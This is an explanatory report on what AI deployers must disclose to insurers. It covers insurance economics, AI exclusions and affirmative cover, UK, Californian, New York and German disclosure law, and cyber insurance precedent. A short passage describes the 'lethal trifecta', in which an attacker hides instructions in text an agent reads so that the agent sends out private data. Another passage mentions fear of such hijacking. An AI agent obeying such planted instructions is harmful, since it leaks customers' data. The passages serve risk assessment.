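# What AI deployers should be obliged to disclose to their insurers

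## How insurance works and who insures AI risks

Insurance is a contract in which a buyer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and an insurer promises to pay for certain losses. The insurer has to set the premium in advance, but the buyer usually knows more about the risk. A shipowner, for example, knows the state of the hull. Insurance law and practice therefore make buyers disclose what they know. The problem is harder when the buyer uses artificial intelligence (AI), because an outsider can rarely see how a company uses AI, and the company itself may know little about the model inside the system it runs.

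### The parties

Suppose an online retailer wants an AI agent to answer customers, look up their orders and issue refunds. It buys access to a model from a developer, a company that builds models and supplies them to others, and connects the model to its order database and refund system. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its business. The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in tests, while the retailer knows which permissions it gave the agent and how many staff check the refunds.

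When the agent gets something wrong, the customer complains to the retailer. Sometimes the loss is small, as when false information from a chatbot cost Air Canada CAD 812, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A larger loss would be hard to recover from the AI developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Several developers protect customers against intellectual property claims, but that protection does not cover injury, discrimination or defamation.

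To get insurance, the retailer goes to a broker, who advises it, helps it complete a proposal form (the insurer's questionnaire, called an application in the United States) and takes the form to insurers. Sometimes a specialist agency assesses the risk on an insurer's behalf. An insurer that accepts the risk may pass part of it to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Armilla, an agency that deals only in AI insurance, sells cover through the Lloyd's of London market with backing from Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re, according to *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026). The companies at the far end of such a chain cover an AI agent they will never examine, so they depend on what the retailer wrote on the form.

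### Pricing a risk the insurer cannot see

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to take a risk, on what terms and at what price. The price starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose every serious agent failure costs $1 million. A careful deployer has a 2% chance of one in a given year, so its expected loss is $20,000. A careless deployer has a 10% chance, so its expected loss is $100,000.

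If half of all deployers are careful and half careless, and the insurer cannot tell which are which, it has to charge everyone the average (leaving aside its expenses and profit):

0.5 × $20,000 + 0.5 × $100,000 = $60,000

With 100 customers paying $60,000 each, the insurer collects $6 million and expects to pay out $6 million. The careful deployers are paying three times their expected loss of $20,000. A business will usually pay more than its expected loss to avoid a possible $1 million bill, but perhaps not that much more. If the careful half would pay at most $30,000, they leave. The insurer then collects $3 million from the 50 careless deployers and expects to pay them $5 million, so it has to raise the price to $100,000. Economists call this adverse selection. The riskier customers stay, and the careful deployers go without insurance they would happily have bought at $25,000.

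An insurer can partly sort its customers without asking them anything. It can offer a cheaper policy with a large deductible (the first part of any loss, which the buyer pays itself). This policy will appeal more to careful deployers than to careless ones, but it leaves them with only partial cover. Careful deployers would do better to prove that they are careful and get full cover at a lower price. However, careless deployers can also claim to be careful, so the insurer needs some reason to believe what deployers tell it.

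Moral hazard arises after the policy is sold. Suppose the retailer pays $30,000 a year for staff to review large refunds, and the review cuts its expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000. Without insurance, the review is worth the money. With full insurance at a premium that doesn't depend on the review, the retailer saves $30,000 by dropping it, and the insurer's expected claims rise by $80,000. An insurer that could observe the review would charge $20,000 with it and $100,000 without it, so the retailer would keep it.

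Neither problem is unique to AI. CSIS traces the theory to work by George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz in the 1970s, and argues that AI now fits its main prediction, that cover shrinks when sellers cannot verify what buyers know. CSIS relies on an October 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, which found that generative AI failed three of nine long-standing criteria for insurability. CSIS lists information asymmetry among the three in both its summary and its main text, though the two lists differ on another criterion (loss frequency in the summary, average loss in the main text).

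### Which existing policies might pay

Most businesses already hold several policies, and insurers drafted the older ones without AI in mind. If a fraudster tricks the retailer's agent into handing over other customers' addresses, that looks like a data breach, and a cyber policy may pay. If the agent invents a damaging claim about a rival's product and the rival sues, the cyber policy probably will not pay. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reported in March 2026 that cyber insurance may cover AI as a means of attack but generally does not cover liability for what an AI system produces, according to Captive.com's summary, *Gallagher Re: AI Risks Expose Gaps in Insurance Coverage*.

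Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions or E&O, pays when negligent work costs someone else money. The technology version protects companies that sell technology services, so Gallagher Re thinks it is of limited use to a business that only uses a tool it bought. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. It might pay if the agent told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the customer suffered burns. Directors' and officers' (D&O) cover protects the people who run the company. The law firm Jones Day, in *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), suggests it may pay for investigations or investor lawsuits after a company overstated its AI capabilities.

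Which policy pays depends largely on how the claimant frames the claim. Another law firm, Fenwick, calls this "classification risk" in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* and points out that it affects retailers and manufacturers that use bought-in tools as much as technology companies. One faulty agent could lead to claims under all four policies, with a different coverage gap in each.

### Silent cover, exclusions and affirmative cover

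By late 2026 insurers were responding to AI in three ways. The oldest is to do nothing. This leaves silent AI cover, where a policy neither mentions AI nor prices it, so an AI loss may be insured by default. CSIS describes this as the usual position under the broad policies that businesses hold today. The deployer pays nothing extra but learns whether it has cover only when it makes a claim, and the insurer carries a risk it has not counted. CSIS quotes the broker Lockton Re as saying in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A single fault can also cause many claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which can pass a whole defective run and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

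Exclusions are the second response. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers build. In January 2026 it made three optional generative AI exclusions available:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes personal and advertising injury only.
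- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data and able to create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. The retailer's agent clearly meets this definition. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that a builder who used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job could also have a later claim excluded, because the exclusion depends only on whether the claim arose out of generative AI, not on how much of the work AI did.

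Some insurers have gone further with their own wording. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies excludes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS observes that a claimant could therefore remove the cover just by alleging that AI was used.

The number of policies that now carry an AI exclusion is unknown. Trades Coverage, an American insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Rosanes reported those figures in August. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), published in September, repeats the 2,369 figure, but its headline presents filings as policies. An insurer files a form with a state regulator to gain the right to use it, and may then attach it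 to every policy, to a few risky accounts or to none. AIG has filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

States rejected fewer than 1% of the AI exclusions filed between January and late April 2026, according to an analysis by Insuraviews, which studies insurance filings. The Big "I", the American independent agents' association, reported the finding in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once an ordinary policy has reached its limit.

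Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that an underwriter who cannot exclude one exposure may refuse the whole customer. The argument has some merit, because a retailer whose general liability policy excludes AI is better off than one with no policy. It is weaker where the customer cannot buy the missing cover elsewhere. Trades Coverage found no standalone replacement for contractors from admitted insurers, which are those licensed by the state in which they sell. Competition may also limit the use of exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects some insurers to hesitate to exclude AI because a policy without it is harder to sell, and others to charge extra for the risk.

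The third response is to charge for the risk through affirmative AI cover, which names AI losses as insured, either in a separate policy or in wording added to an existing one. According to CSIS, the British insurance agency CFC put AI wording into seven of its product lines in June 2026. McGee (2026) reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that CFC added affirmative cover to its intellectual property policy in September, following the insurer Beazley. In October, Law360 reported in *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* that some British insurers were moving to affirmative wording across major commercial lines while American ones stayed with exclusions. The amounts on offer remain modest, and CSIS puts the ceiling for specialist products at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Explicit wording does not always cover more than a policy that doesn't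 mention AI, because, as Fenwick warns, a list of named AI losses can leave out the one that happens.

### What insurers publicly claim to cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed map of the three responses. It compares 55 AI threats, mostly from published security catalogues, with 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs and settled their disagreements by discussion.

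| Position | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

Leung and colleagues call their 52.7% figure an upper bound. They coded public statements, not policy wordings, and counted "hallucination" (a model's confident production of false content) as covered if a product page named it. Their choice of items also raises the figure, since more than half of the 26 were affirmative products. The count gives a small specialist policy the same weight as an exclusion that any American insurer using ISO forms can attach. They treated the ISO exclusions as applying to only three threats, but acknowledge that a broad reading would exclude many more.

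Another map, which the Geneva Association adapted from work by the broker Aon, shows far less coverage. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight standard types of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS reproduces that table but also says that today's policies generally cover AI, and it is hard to see how both can be right. A deployer cannot tell from either map whether its own policy will pay.

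In the study, copyright and other intellectual property infringement received nine affirmative codes, hallucination eight, and employees' unauthorised use of AI tools none. The number of products that cover a threat has little to do with how often it occurs. A companion paper matched the same threats to 3,054 public incidents and found none for model drift, the gradual decay of a model's accuracy, which seven products cover. Three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

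An AI agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out, because an attacker can hide instructions in the text that make the agent send the data. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". The retailer's customer service agent has all three parts if it can access orders and email. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covered or excluded this combination, and they advise underwriters to consider it when deciding whether to accept, refuse or set conditions on a risk. To do that, underwriters need to know how the retailer has set up its agent.

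### What disclosure changes

Underwriters seldom learn how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and concluded that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI", as quoted by CSIS. Insurers often could not tell whether a customer used AI at all.

Under silent cover, an insurer in that position gives careful and careless retailers the same AI protection at no charge. The retailer also has reason to worry, because the law may oblige it to mention the agent even if the proposal form has no question about it. Under affirmative cover, an insurer without facts about permissions, review and past failures is back to charging the $60,000 premium. Disclosure lets the insurer begin to distinguish one deployer from another and count how many of its customers rely on the same model. Disclosure alone is not enough to set the right premium, because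 AI losses have little history and vary widely. The false-content and copyright cases that CSIS lists range from Air Canada's CAD 812 to a $1.5 billion settlement by the developer Anthropic.

Disclosure could affect deployers most through its effect on exclusions. An insurer that cannot distinguish a chatbot quoting opening hours from an agent issuing refunds has good reason to exclude both. Insuraviews' analysts expect exclusions to split over time into blanket ones and ones that restore cover for AI use the customer has disclosed and the insurer can audit.

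## What insurance law already requires a deployer to disclose

Insurance law can require a buyer to volunteer every fact that matters, or only to answer the insurer's questions truthfully. The choice affects who bears the loss when the insurer doesn't ask about something important. If the online retailer's proposal form doesn't mention AI, a duty to volunteer may still require the retailer to describe its AI customer service agent, while a duty to answer questions doesn't. British law starts from a duty to volunteer, German law starts from a duty to answer questions, and American states fall in between.

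### The reasoning in *Carter v Boehm*

The duty to volunteer information to an insurer goes back to *Carter v Boehm*, decided by the Court of King's Bench in 1766. Roger Carter, the governor of Fort Marlborough in Sumatra, wanted to insure his private stock of goods against the fort's capture by a foreign enemy. (The law report calls him George, his brother's name.) According to the historian Robin Pearson, Charles Boehm signed the policy for £10,000 in London on 9 May 1760. The French had already taken the fort in April, but London was six to eight months away by sail.

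Boehm refused to pay, arguing that Carter had concealed the fort's weakness and the likelihood of an attack. Boehm had some evidence for this. In September 1759 Carter had written to the East India Company, which owned the fort, that nobody could hold it against the French. Carter had also received a letter reporting that the French had considered attacking it the year before.

In *Carter v Boehm*, Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, reasoned that an insured must disclose because the facts that determine the chance of a loss "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only", as Fenchurch Law's *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly* quotes him, and the underwriter has to trust the insured not to hold any back. Carter, the insured, still won, because the war was public knowledge and Boehm, the underwriter, had signed without asking about the fort. The case also established what an insured may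 be "innocently silent" about, including anything the underwriter knows, ought to know or chooses not to be told.

Both halves of the judgment apply easily to AI. Only the retailer has its test results, but any underwriter can be expected to have heard that language models tend to make things up, as with the war with France.

### Fair presentation in the UK

In Britain, section 3 of the *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business buying insurance to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before the contract begins. The law treats a renewal as a new contract, so the business must do this again each time it renews.

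Suppose the retailer is British and, in tests before launch, its agent paid 15 of 500 fraudulent refund requests. The retailer has to disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, which it could do here by reporting the figure. If it falls short of that, it can still comply by giving enough information to put a prudent insurer on notice that it needs to ask more. Saying only "We use AI to improve customer service" would almost certainly not be enough, but it would probably be enough to say that tests found weaknesses in the agent's fraud checks and that the results are available on request.

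The presentation also has to be "reasonably clear and accessible" to a prudent insurer. The retailer would probably fail this test if it handed over six months of raw logs, even if they contained every bad refund. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, the requirement targets "data dumps" that overwhelm the insurer with undigested information, and an overly brief or cryptic presentation would not meet it either. A short summary of the failures, with the logs attached, avoids both problems.

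Statements of fact must be substantially correct, while statements of expectation or belief need only be made in good faith. If the retailer writes that the agent cannot refund more than £200, and a configuration error lets it refund £2,000, the retailer has misrepresented the risk even if it honestly believed the limit was £200. But it can write that it expects the agent to make fewer mistakes than its staff, as long as it sincerely expects this.

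Section 3 does not require a deployer to disclose facts that reduce the risk, facts the insurer knows or is presumed to know, or facts for which the insurer has waived disclosure. These exceptions apply only if the insurer has not asked about the facts, and they never excuse a false statement.

Insurers have a reason to word their questions carefully, because a narrow question can waive disclosure of what it leaves out. In *Clarendon Dental Spa v Aviva*, which the law firm Simmons & Simmons reviews in *The Insurance Act 2015* (2026), the insurer's form asked about the insolvency of the business and of its partners and directors. The court read this as referring to current partners and directors, and held that the insurer had waived disclosure about anyone else. A form that asks only whether the retailer uses AI "to make lending or hiring decisions" could have the same effect. The retailer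 could truthfully answer no and reasonably infer that the insurer had no interest in its refund agent. If the form doesn't mention AI at all, the duty to volunteer information remains, because there is no question from which to infer a limit.

### Which facts are material

Under section 7, a circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's judgement on whether to take the risk and on what terms. According to Simmons & Simmons, the court in *Berkshire Assets v AXA* (2021) accepted that a fact need not be decisive, as long as a prudent insurer would want to take it into account. Facts that merely raise doubts can qualify. Courts judge materiality as of the time of the sale, without hindsight.

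The 15 failures are therefore probably material to a policy that covers the agent's refunds. It is less clear whether a failure is material once the engineers have fixed it. The retailer could argue that the agent it is insuring now passes the test, and the insurer could reply that an agent that failed in one way may fail in similar ways.

Allegations can be material too. In *Brotherton*, the Court of Appeal thought it "self-evident" that rumours and allegations may affect a prudent underwriter. Simmons & Simmons base this point mainly on cases about criminal charges, but the same reasoning could cover a customer's complaint that the agent gave her address to a stranger, even if the retailer thinks she is wrong. Section 7 also defines "circumstance" to include any communication the insured has received, so if the developer emails its customers about a flaw in the model, the retailer may need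 to disclose the email itself.

The Act gives three examples of what may be material: special or unusual facts about the risk, particular concerns that led the insured to seek cover, and anything that people in that class of insurance and field of activity generally understand a presentation should cover. The second could easily apply to a deployer. In *Carter v Boehm*, Carter's counsel argued that an insured must reveal facts but not his "ideas or speculations" about them, but under the Act, a retailer that buys AI cover because its security team fears that hidden instructions could hijack its agent should probably mention the fear, even if no attack has happened.

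### Whose knowledge counts

Under section 4 of the Act, a company is treated as knowing only what its senior management and the individuals responsible for its insurance know. Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how the company's activities are managed or organised.

Courts decide whether someone is senior management by what they do rather than by their title. In *Delos Shipbuilding v AGCS*, which Simmons & Simmons also review, a shipowning company had not disclosed criminal charges against its only director. The Court of Appeal held that the company did not know about the charges, because the director was a nominee who acted on the owners' instructions and so was not senior management. The same approach could work against a deployer if, for example, the retailer's head of automation decides how customer service runs, since she may then count as senior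 management without a seat on the board.

An engineer's knowledge of a failed test does not normally count as the company's knowledge. But a company also "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it should have revealed. According to the explanatory notes, this can include relevant information about the risk held by people below senior management. A retailer seeking cover for an agent can hardly claim to have searched reasonably if it never asked the people who test the agent. The retailer therefore probably ought to know about a failed test in the engineering team's records, even if no manager has seen it.

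The notes suggest, however, that a search may not be expected to produce an employee's admission of his own negligence. If the engineer switched off a filter by mistake and told nobody, the retailer would have a good argument that a reasonable search would not have uncovered this.

If the engineer fills in the technical answers on the insurance application, everything she knows about the agent may become part of the company's actual knowledge, regardless of what a search would have found. This is because, according to the notes, the people responsible for the company's insurance are expected to include any employee who helps collect data for it. The retailer should therefore ask her about matters the form doesn't cover as well as those it does.

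Under section 6, an individual is treated as knowing anything they suspected and would have known if they had not deliberately avoided checking. If the operations director hears that the agent is paying fraudulent claims and postpones an investigation until after the renewal, the retailer is treated as knowing what the investigation would have confirmed.

Without such a suspicion, the retailer faces no legal penalty for its ignorance. Section 4 requires a search of available information, but its wording does not oblige a company to create information by running new tests. A careless retailer that runs no tests may therefore have nothing to report, even though a careful one that runs 500 has 15 failures to report. The duty to volunteer information may not correct this on its own, but an insurer can by asking what testing the applicant has done.

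### Information that other people hold

The model's developer holds much of what an insurer would like to know about the AI agent. Section 4(7) extends the reasonable search to information held "by any other person", such as the insured's agent or a person the policy covers. A developer is usually neither, but the examples aren't exhaustive. According to the notes, the search may go beyond the insured where that would be reasonable and the information is available to the insured, and the scope is "intended to be flexible".

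The word "available" matters most here. Section 4(6) covers "information available to the insured", so the retailer does not have to disclose everything the developer knows. Whether it has to find out depends on how easily it could:

- Developers often publish a system card, a document that reports how a model performed in tests and describes its known limits. Anyone can read it, so a reasonable search for an agent built on that model probably includes it.
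- Logs that the developer stores in the retailer's own account are available too, although they are on someone else's servers.
- A contractor that runs the agent for the retailer may be what the notes call an "agent to know", someone with a duty to pass relevant information on. A court may well count its knowledge.
- Unpublished test results are probably not available if the developer has refused to share them or the retailer has no practical way to get them.

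Intermediate cases are harder. Suppose the developer would send customers a more detailed safety report if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but the retailer never asked for it. The report is arguably available, and whether a reasonable search includes asking for it may depend on the size of the policy and how much the agent can do. A contractual right to such reports strengthens the case for counting them as available, so a deployer that negotiates better access to its developer's information may also widen its own duty to disclose.

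Under section 4(4), the retailer does not count as knowing what its broker learned in confidence from another client, such as the fact that the same model caused a serious loss.

### What the insurer is taken to know

The retailer need not volunteer what the insurer already knows or ought to know. Under section 5, an insurer knows what the individuals who take part in the underwriting decision know. It ought to know what its other employees or agents know and should have passed on, such as a surveyor's report. It also ought to know information it holds that is readily available to the underwriter. If the retailer described its AI agent to the same insurer last year for a cyber policy, and the description is in a shared database, the retailer can argue that the liability underwriter ought to have found it.

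The law also presumes that an insurer knows two kinds of general information. One is common knowledge, which by now surely includes that chatbots invent things. The other is whatever an insurer offering that class of insurance to that field would reasonably be expected to know in the ordinary course of business. An insurer selling AI cover to retailers, for example, should know that the "lethal trifecta" leaves an agent open to data theft. A general liability insurer may have a better excuse for not knowing this because, according to the notes, an insurer's insight into an industry may be limited to matters relevant to the type of insurance it sells.

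The retailer therefore ought to know what a published system card says, and a specialist AI insurer may be presumed to know it too. But the insurer cannot tell that the card applies to the retailer's agent unless it knows which model and version the agent uses. The retailer should disclose both, and point out any known weakness that matters for its own setup. If it sends only a link to the card, the insurer might miss that weakness in a long document.

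### Could an insurer's AI tools count against it?

The law firm Browne Jacobson suggested in *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?* (July 2026) that insurers could be presumed to know much more than they are now. Underwriting platforms can now search company filings, news, social media and satellite images. If such platforms become standard, an insurer might be deemed to know what a platform could reasonably have discovered, even if the insured never disclosed it. Browne Jacobson call this a "credible argument" but acknowledge that no court has specifically addressed it.

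The wording of section 5 makes the argument harder to make than it first looks. An insurer "knows" only what certain individuals know, so a fact doesn't qualify if a program could have found it but didn't, or found it but showed it to nobody. Stored results could qualify as information "held by the insurer" and readily available. A news story that the insurer's tool never retrieved is not held by the insurer in any ordinary sense.

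The remaining category is the general knowledge expected of an insurer in the ordinary course of business. The explanatory notes describe this as insight into an industry, which seems to mean knowledge about retailers in general rather than about one retailer. One could still argue that if every insurer in a market scans each applicant's website, each would be expected to know what the scan reveals. But Parliament gave the insured an express duty to search, which extends to information that other people hold, and gave the insurer no equivalent. A court that made insurers responsible for everything their tools could find would be adding a duty to search that Parliament did not give them.

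The argument is probably right if the insurer ran the tool and kept the results, but doubtful otherwise. Even the broad version would give a deployer limited help, because a search could find the retailer's press release about its new agent but not the agent's permissions or the 15 failed tests. The retailer also loses the exception once the insurer asks about the information.

Browne Jacobson also suggest that if underwriters use AI to read submissions, a long and disorganised data dump may become "accessible" in a way that it wasn't in 2015. This suggestion fits the Act's wording better, because the standard depends on what is clear and accessible to a prudent insurer, and prudent insurers' methods change. It would still be unwise to rely on it yet, because the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) treat undigested data as the insured's failure, even though they also describe insurers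 as having a more active role in asking questions.

### American states

American courts also trace their disclosure law to *Carter v Boehm*, but many have moved away from it. State law governs most insurance, and disclosure rules vary by state.

California law is fairly close to British law. Section 332 of the state's Insurance Code requires each party to disclose in good faith the material facts that it knows and the other has no means of finding out. Under section 331, even unintentional concealment allows the injured party to rescind the contract, or cancel it from the start. Under section 333, a party need not disclose what the other knows or ought to know, or facts about a risk the policy excludes, unless those facts matter for some other reason. A Californian retailer whose general liability policy excludes all generative AI losses may therefore need to volunteer little to that insurer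 about its AI agent.

California's duty to disclose covers facts the party knows but, unlike the British duty, does not expressly require a search. General agency law may still attribute an engineer's knowledge to the company when it concerns her job. In *Thompson v. Occidental Life* (1973), a life insurance case, the California Supreme Court explained that an insurer has no ground to rescind if the applicant honestly did not know the facts or did not appreciate their significance.

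New York law gives more weight to what the applicant stated. Section 3105 of the state's Insurance Law covers misrepresentations, which are false statements of past or present fact that induce the insurer to make the contract. A misrepresentation defeats cover only if it is material, which requires that the insurer would have refused to make that contract had it known the truth. The British test of materiality is based on a hypothetical prudent insurer, although a British insurer must also show under section 8 that it would itself have acted differently.

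American marine insurance law largely keeps the older, stricter duty of disclosure. For other kinds of insurance, American courts have often excused applicants who did not disclose something the insurer had not asked about, unless they concealed it fraudulently. The leading case is *Penn Mutual v. Mechanics' Savings Bank* (1896), a federal appeals decision on life insurance. The usual justification is that an insurer that writes a detailed questionnaire knows better than the applicant what information it needs, which is not yet clearly true for AI.

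### Germany's written questions

Germany also required policyholders to volunteer material facts until it reformed its Insurance Contract Act in 2008. Under section 19, a policyholder must now disclose the circumstances it knows of that are relevant to the insurer's decision and that the insurer has asked about in "text form", such as on paper or by email. The research service of the Deutscher Bundestag explains in *Einzelfragen zur individuellen Risikoprüfung beim Abschluss von Lebensversicherungen* (2022) that insurers are in principle free to decide what is relevant, as long as their questions are lawful. If the insurer's form has no question about AI, a German retailer need not mention its AI agent unless its silence would amount to fraud.

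German law makes the insurer partly responsible for getting the information it needs. A broker's questionnaire generally doesn't trigger the applicant's duty to disclose unless the insurer adopts its questions. An insurer that receives a blank or contradictory answer has to follow it up, unless the applicant is fraudulent. An insurer that already knew the truth cannot rely on the applicant's breach, according to CMS's *Insurance law and regulation in Germany*, a law firm's guide. For large commercial risks, however, the parties can agree on different rules, so a big deployer's obligations may also depend on its contract.

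Section 19 requires applicants to disclose only what they actually know. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) confirmed this in *Nachträgliche Vertragsanpassung wegen Verletzung der vorvertraglichen Anzeigepflicht* (2019). A man applying for disability insurance had not mentioned a broken leg, because the form exempted simple fractures that did not involve a joint. His fracture did involve a joint, but he didn't know that. The BGH held that he had not breached his duty, that negligent ignorance does not count as knowledge, and that the insurer has to prove what the applicant knew. By that standard, the retailer need not disclose a failed test it didn't know about, even if it was careless not to know.

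A business that answers an insurer's questions without checking the facts may lose its cover. *Cyber-Versicherung* (Krahn, 2025) describes a timber wholesaler whose head of IT confirmed to a cyber insurer, without checking, that all work computers had current protection against malware and that the company installed available security updates promptly. After an attack, investigators found a web shop server that no longer received updates and had no antivirus software. The Higher Regional Court in Schleswig upheld the insurer's refusal to pay. It treated confident answers given without sufficient knowledge as fraudulent, even if the head of IT had believed they were true.

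The wholesaler also argued that "work computers" did not include servers. The court disagreed. According to *Cyber insurance* (2025), by the law firm Heuking, it read the insurer's question as a business that trades extensively online would understand it. A retailer asked whether it tests "all AI systems" should not assume that the phrase excludes an AI agent it bought from a vendor.

The BGH and Schleswig decisions are consistent if one distinguishes not knowing from pretending to know. A German retailer that does not know whether its agent failed a test may say so, but it is at fault if it answers "no" without checking.

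The table shows how these rules apply to a material failed test of the retailer's agent, assuming the insurer does not otherwise know about the failure and the parties have not agreed on different rules.

| Situation | UK | California | New York | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior manager knows, and the form does not ask | Must disclose | Must disclose if the insurer cannot find out | Generally no duty, unless silence is fraudulent | No duty, unless silence is fraudulent |
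| Only an engineer knows, and the form does not ask | Probably must disclose | Depends on whether the law attributes her knowledge to the company | Generally no duty | No duty |
| The form asks, and the retailer answers "no" without checking | Misrepresentation, even if honest | Misrepresentation, though honest ignorance may be a defence | Misrepresentation if the insurer would have refused the contract | May count as fraud |

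### What the rules leave open for AI

The biggest gap in the British rules is that nobody yet knows what a prudent insurer would want to be told about an AI agent. Courts usually settle such questions with evidence from underwriters about normal practice, but practice on AI is still forming. There is also little case law. *The Insurance Act 2015*, a review of the Act's first decade by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, found that relatively few cases on it had reached the courts since it came into force in August 2016.

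This uncertainty can hurt insurers as well as deployers. If the retailer never mentioned its agent to a general liability insurer, the insurer must show, to get a remedy, that it would have refused the policy or changed the terms had it known. That will be difficult if the insurer did not ask about AI, had no AI guidelines and charged other customers with similar agents the same price. The retailer's lawyers could also cite Lockton Re's remark that general liability insurers do not price AI risks.

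It is also hard to tell when a failure rate is material. Unlike the presence of a sprinkler system, failure is a matter of degree, because almost any agent will fail some tests if the retailer runs enough of them. The law sets no failure rate, such as 3% or 0.1%, above which failures become material. Materiality may also depend on what the failures were, since one mistaken refund of £50,000 matters more than a hundred rude replies. Until insurers ask for particular figures, a deployer's safest course is to report the failure rate, the worst failures and how it tested the agent.

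The search duty may change most. The retailer's agent could produce a million conversations a year, and nobody would have thought it reasonable to expect the retailer to read them all before renewing a policy. A language model can now read them cheaply and pick out the ones in which the agent paid a false claim. Section 4(6) lets the insured search "by making enquiries or by any other means", and what counts as a reasonable search presumably depends on what is practical. Browne Jacobson's argument about AI research tools seems to apply more naturally to deployers than to insurers, because deployers already have a duty to search. A retailer that uses AI to review its agent's conversations for quality may find it hard to justify not using it to search them before buying insurance.

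## How disclosure failed in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent for insuring AI. For more than twenty years, insurers have asked businesses about computer systems that are complicated, change often and depend on outside suppliers. Insurers learned little from the answers because they tended to ask whether a company had a safeguard, rather than where the company used it or how well it worked. They also had few records of past losses from which to judge which safeguards mattered.

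### What insurers asked

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. People who learned of a breach could sue, so insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff tell this history in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). Later policies also covered other attacks, including ransomware, software that locks a company's files until the company pays.

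Breach laws gave insurers some data about stolen records, but companies seldom had to report other attacks and often kept them quiet to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. Insurers' own claims files were also incomplete. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that the files didn't always show which safeguards a company had at the time of an attack, partly because lawyers overseeing the investigation sometimes preferred not to record them. An insurer with such files cannot tell whether customers who reported using encryption had fewer losses than the others.

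American insurers file many of their forms and pricing formulas with state regulators, so there is a good record of what they asked. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) covers 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. The filings included 34 different proposal forms, whose questions the paper sorts into 118 topics. The median form had 26 questions and the longest had almost 70.

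Insurers asked mostly about data, such as how many records the applicant held and whether these contained medical details or card numbers. One form included a question about whether the applicant hid all but the last four digits of a card number. Few forms covered the applicant's computer systems, and those that did covered basic facts such as the number of internet addresses. Insurers commonly asked whether the applicant had a security policy, but not what the policy required. Only one form included a question about how much the applicant spent on security.

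A "yes" on such a form can be true and still mislead. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. A company that uses MFA but forgot to turn it on for some old accounts can give the same answer as a company that protects every account.

Insurers could have asked more questions or tested the systems themselves, but many did not. Schwarcz and Wolff blame competition. Brokers and clients prefer a light assessment, and an insurer that insists on a thorough one may lose the customer to a rival with an easier form. All insurers might be better off if everyone asked harder questions, but the first to do so could lose customers to those that haven't.

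### How the answers affected prices

Insurers were frank with regulators about how little they knew. The filings that Romanosky and colleagues studied include 56 insurers' explanations of their prices. Some insurers used industry surveys, some relied on their underwriters' judgement, and several looked at what competitors charged. Insurance professionals told the researchers that it is normal to base prices on competitors' prices, but doing so adds no information if the competitors were guessing too. One insurer admitted that it had received no claims in three years. Another used ten years of loss trends from fiduciary liability insurance, a different product that it expected to behave similarly.

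The researchers also found 69 different rate schedules, the formulas that turn facts about an applicant into a premium.

| How the schedule set the premium | Number of schedules |
|---|---|
| The same flat rate for everyone | 15 |
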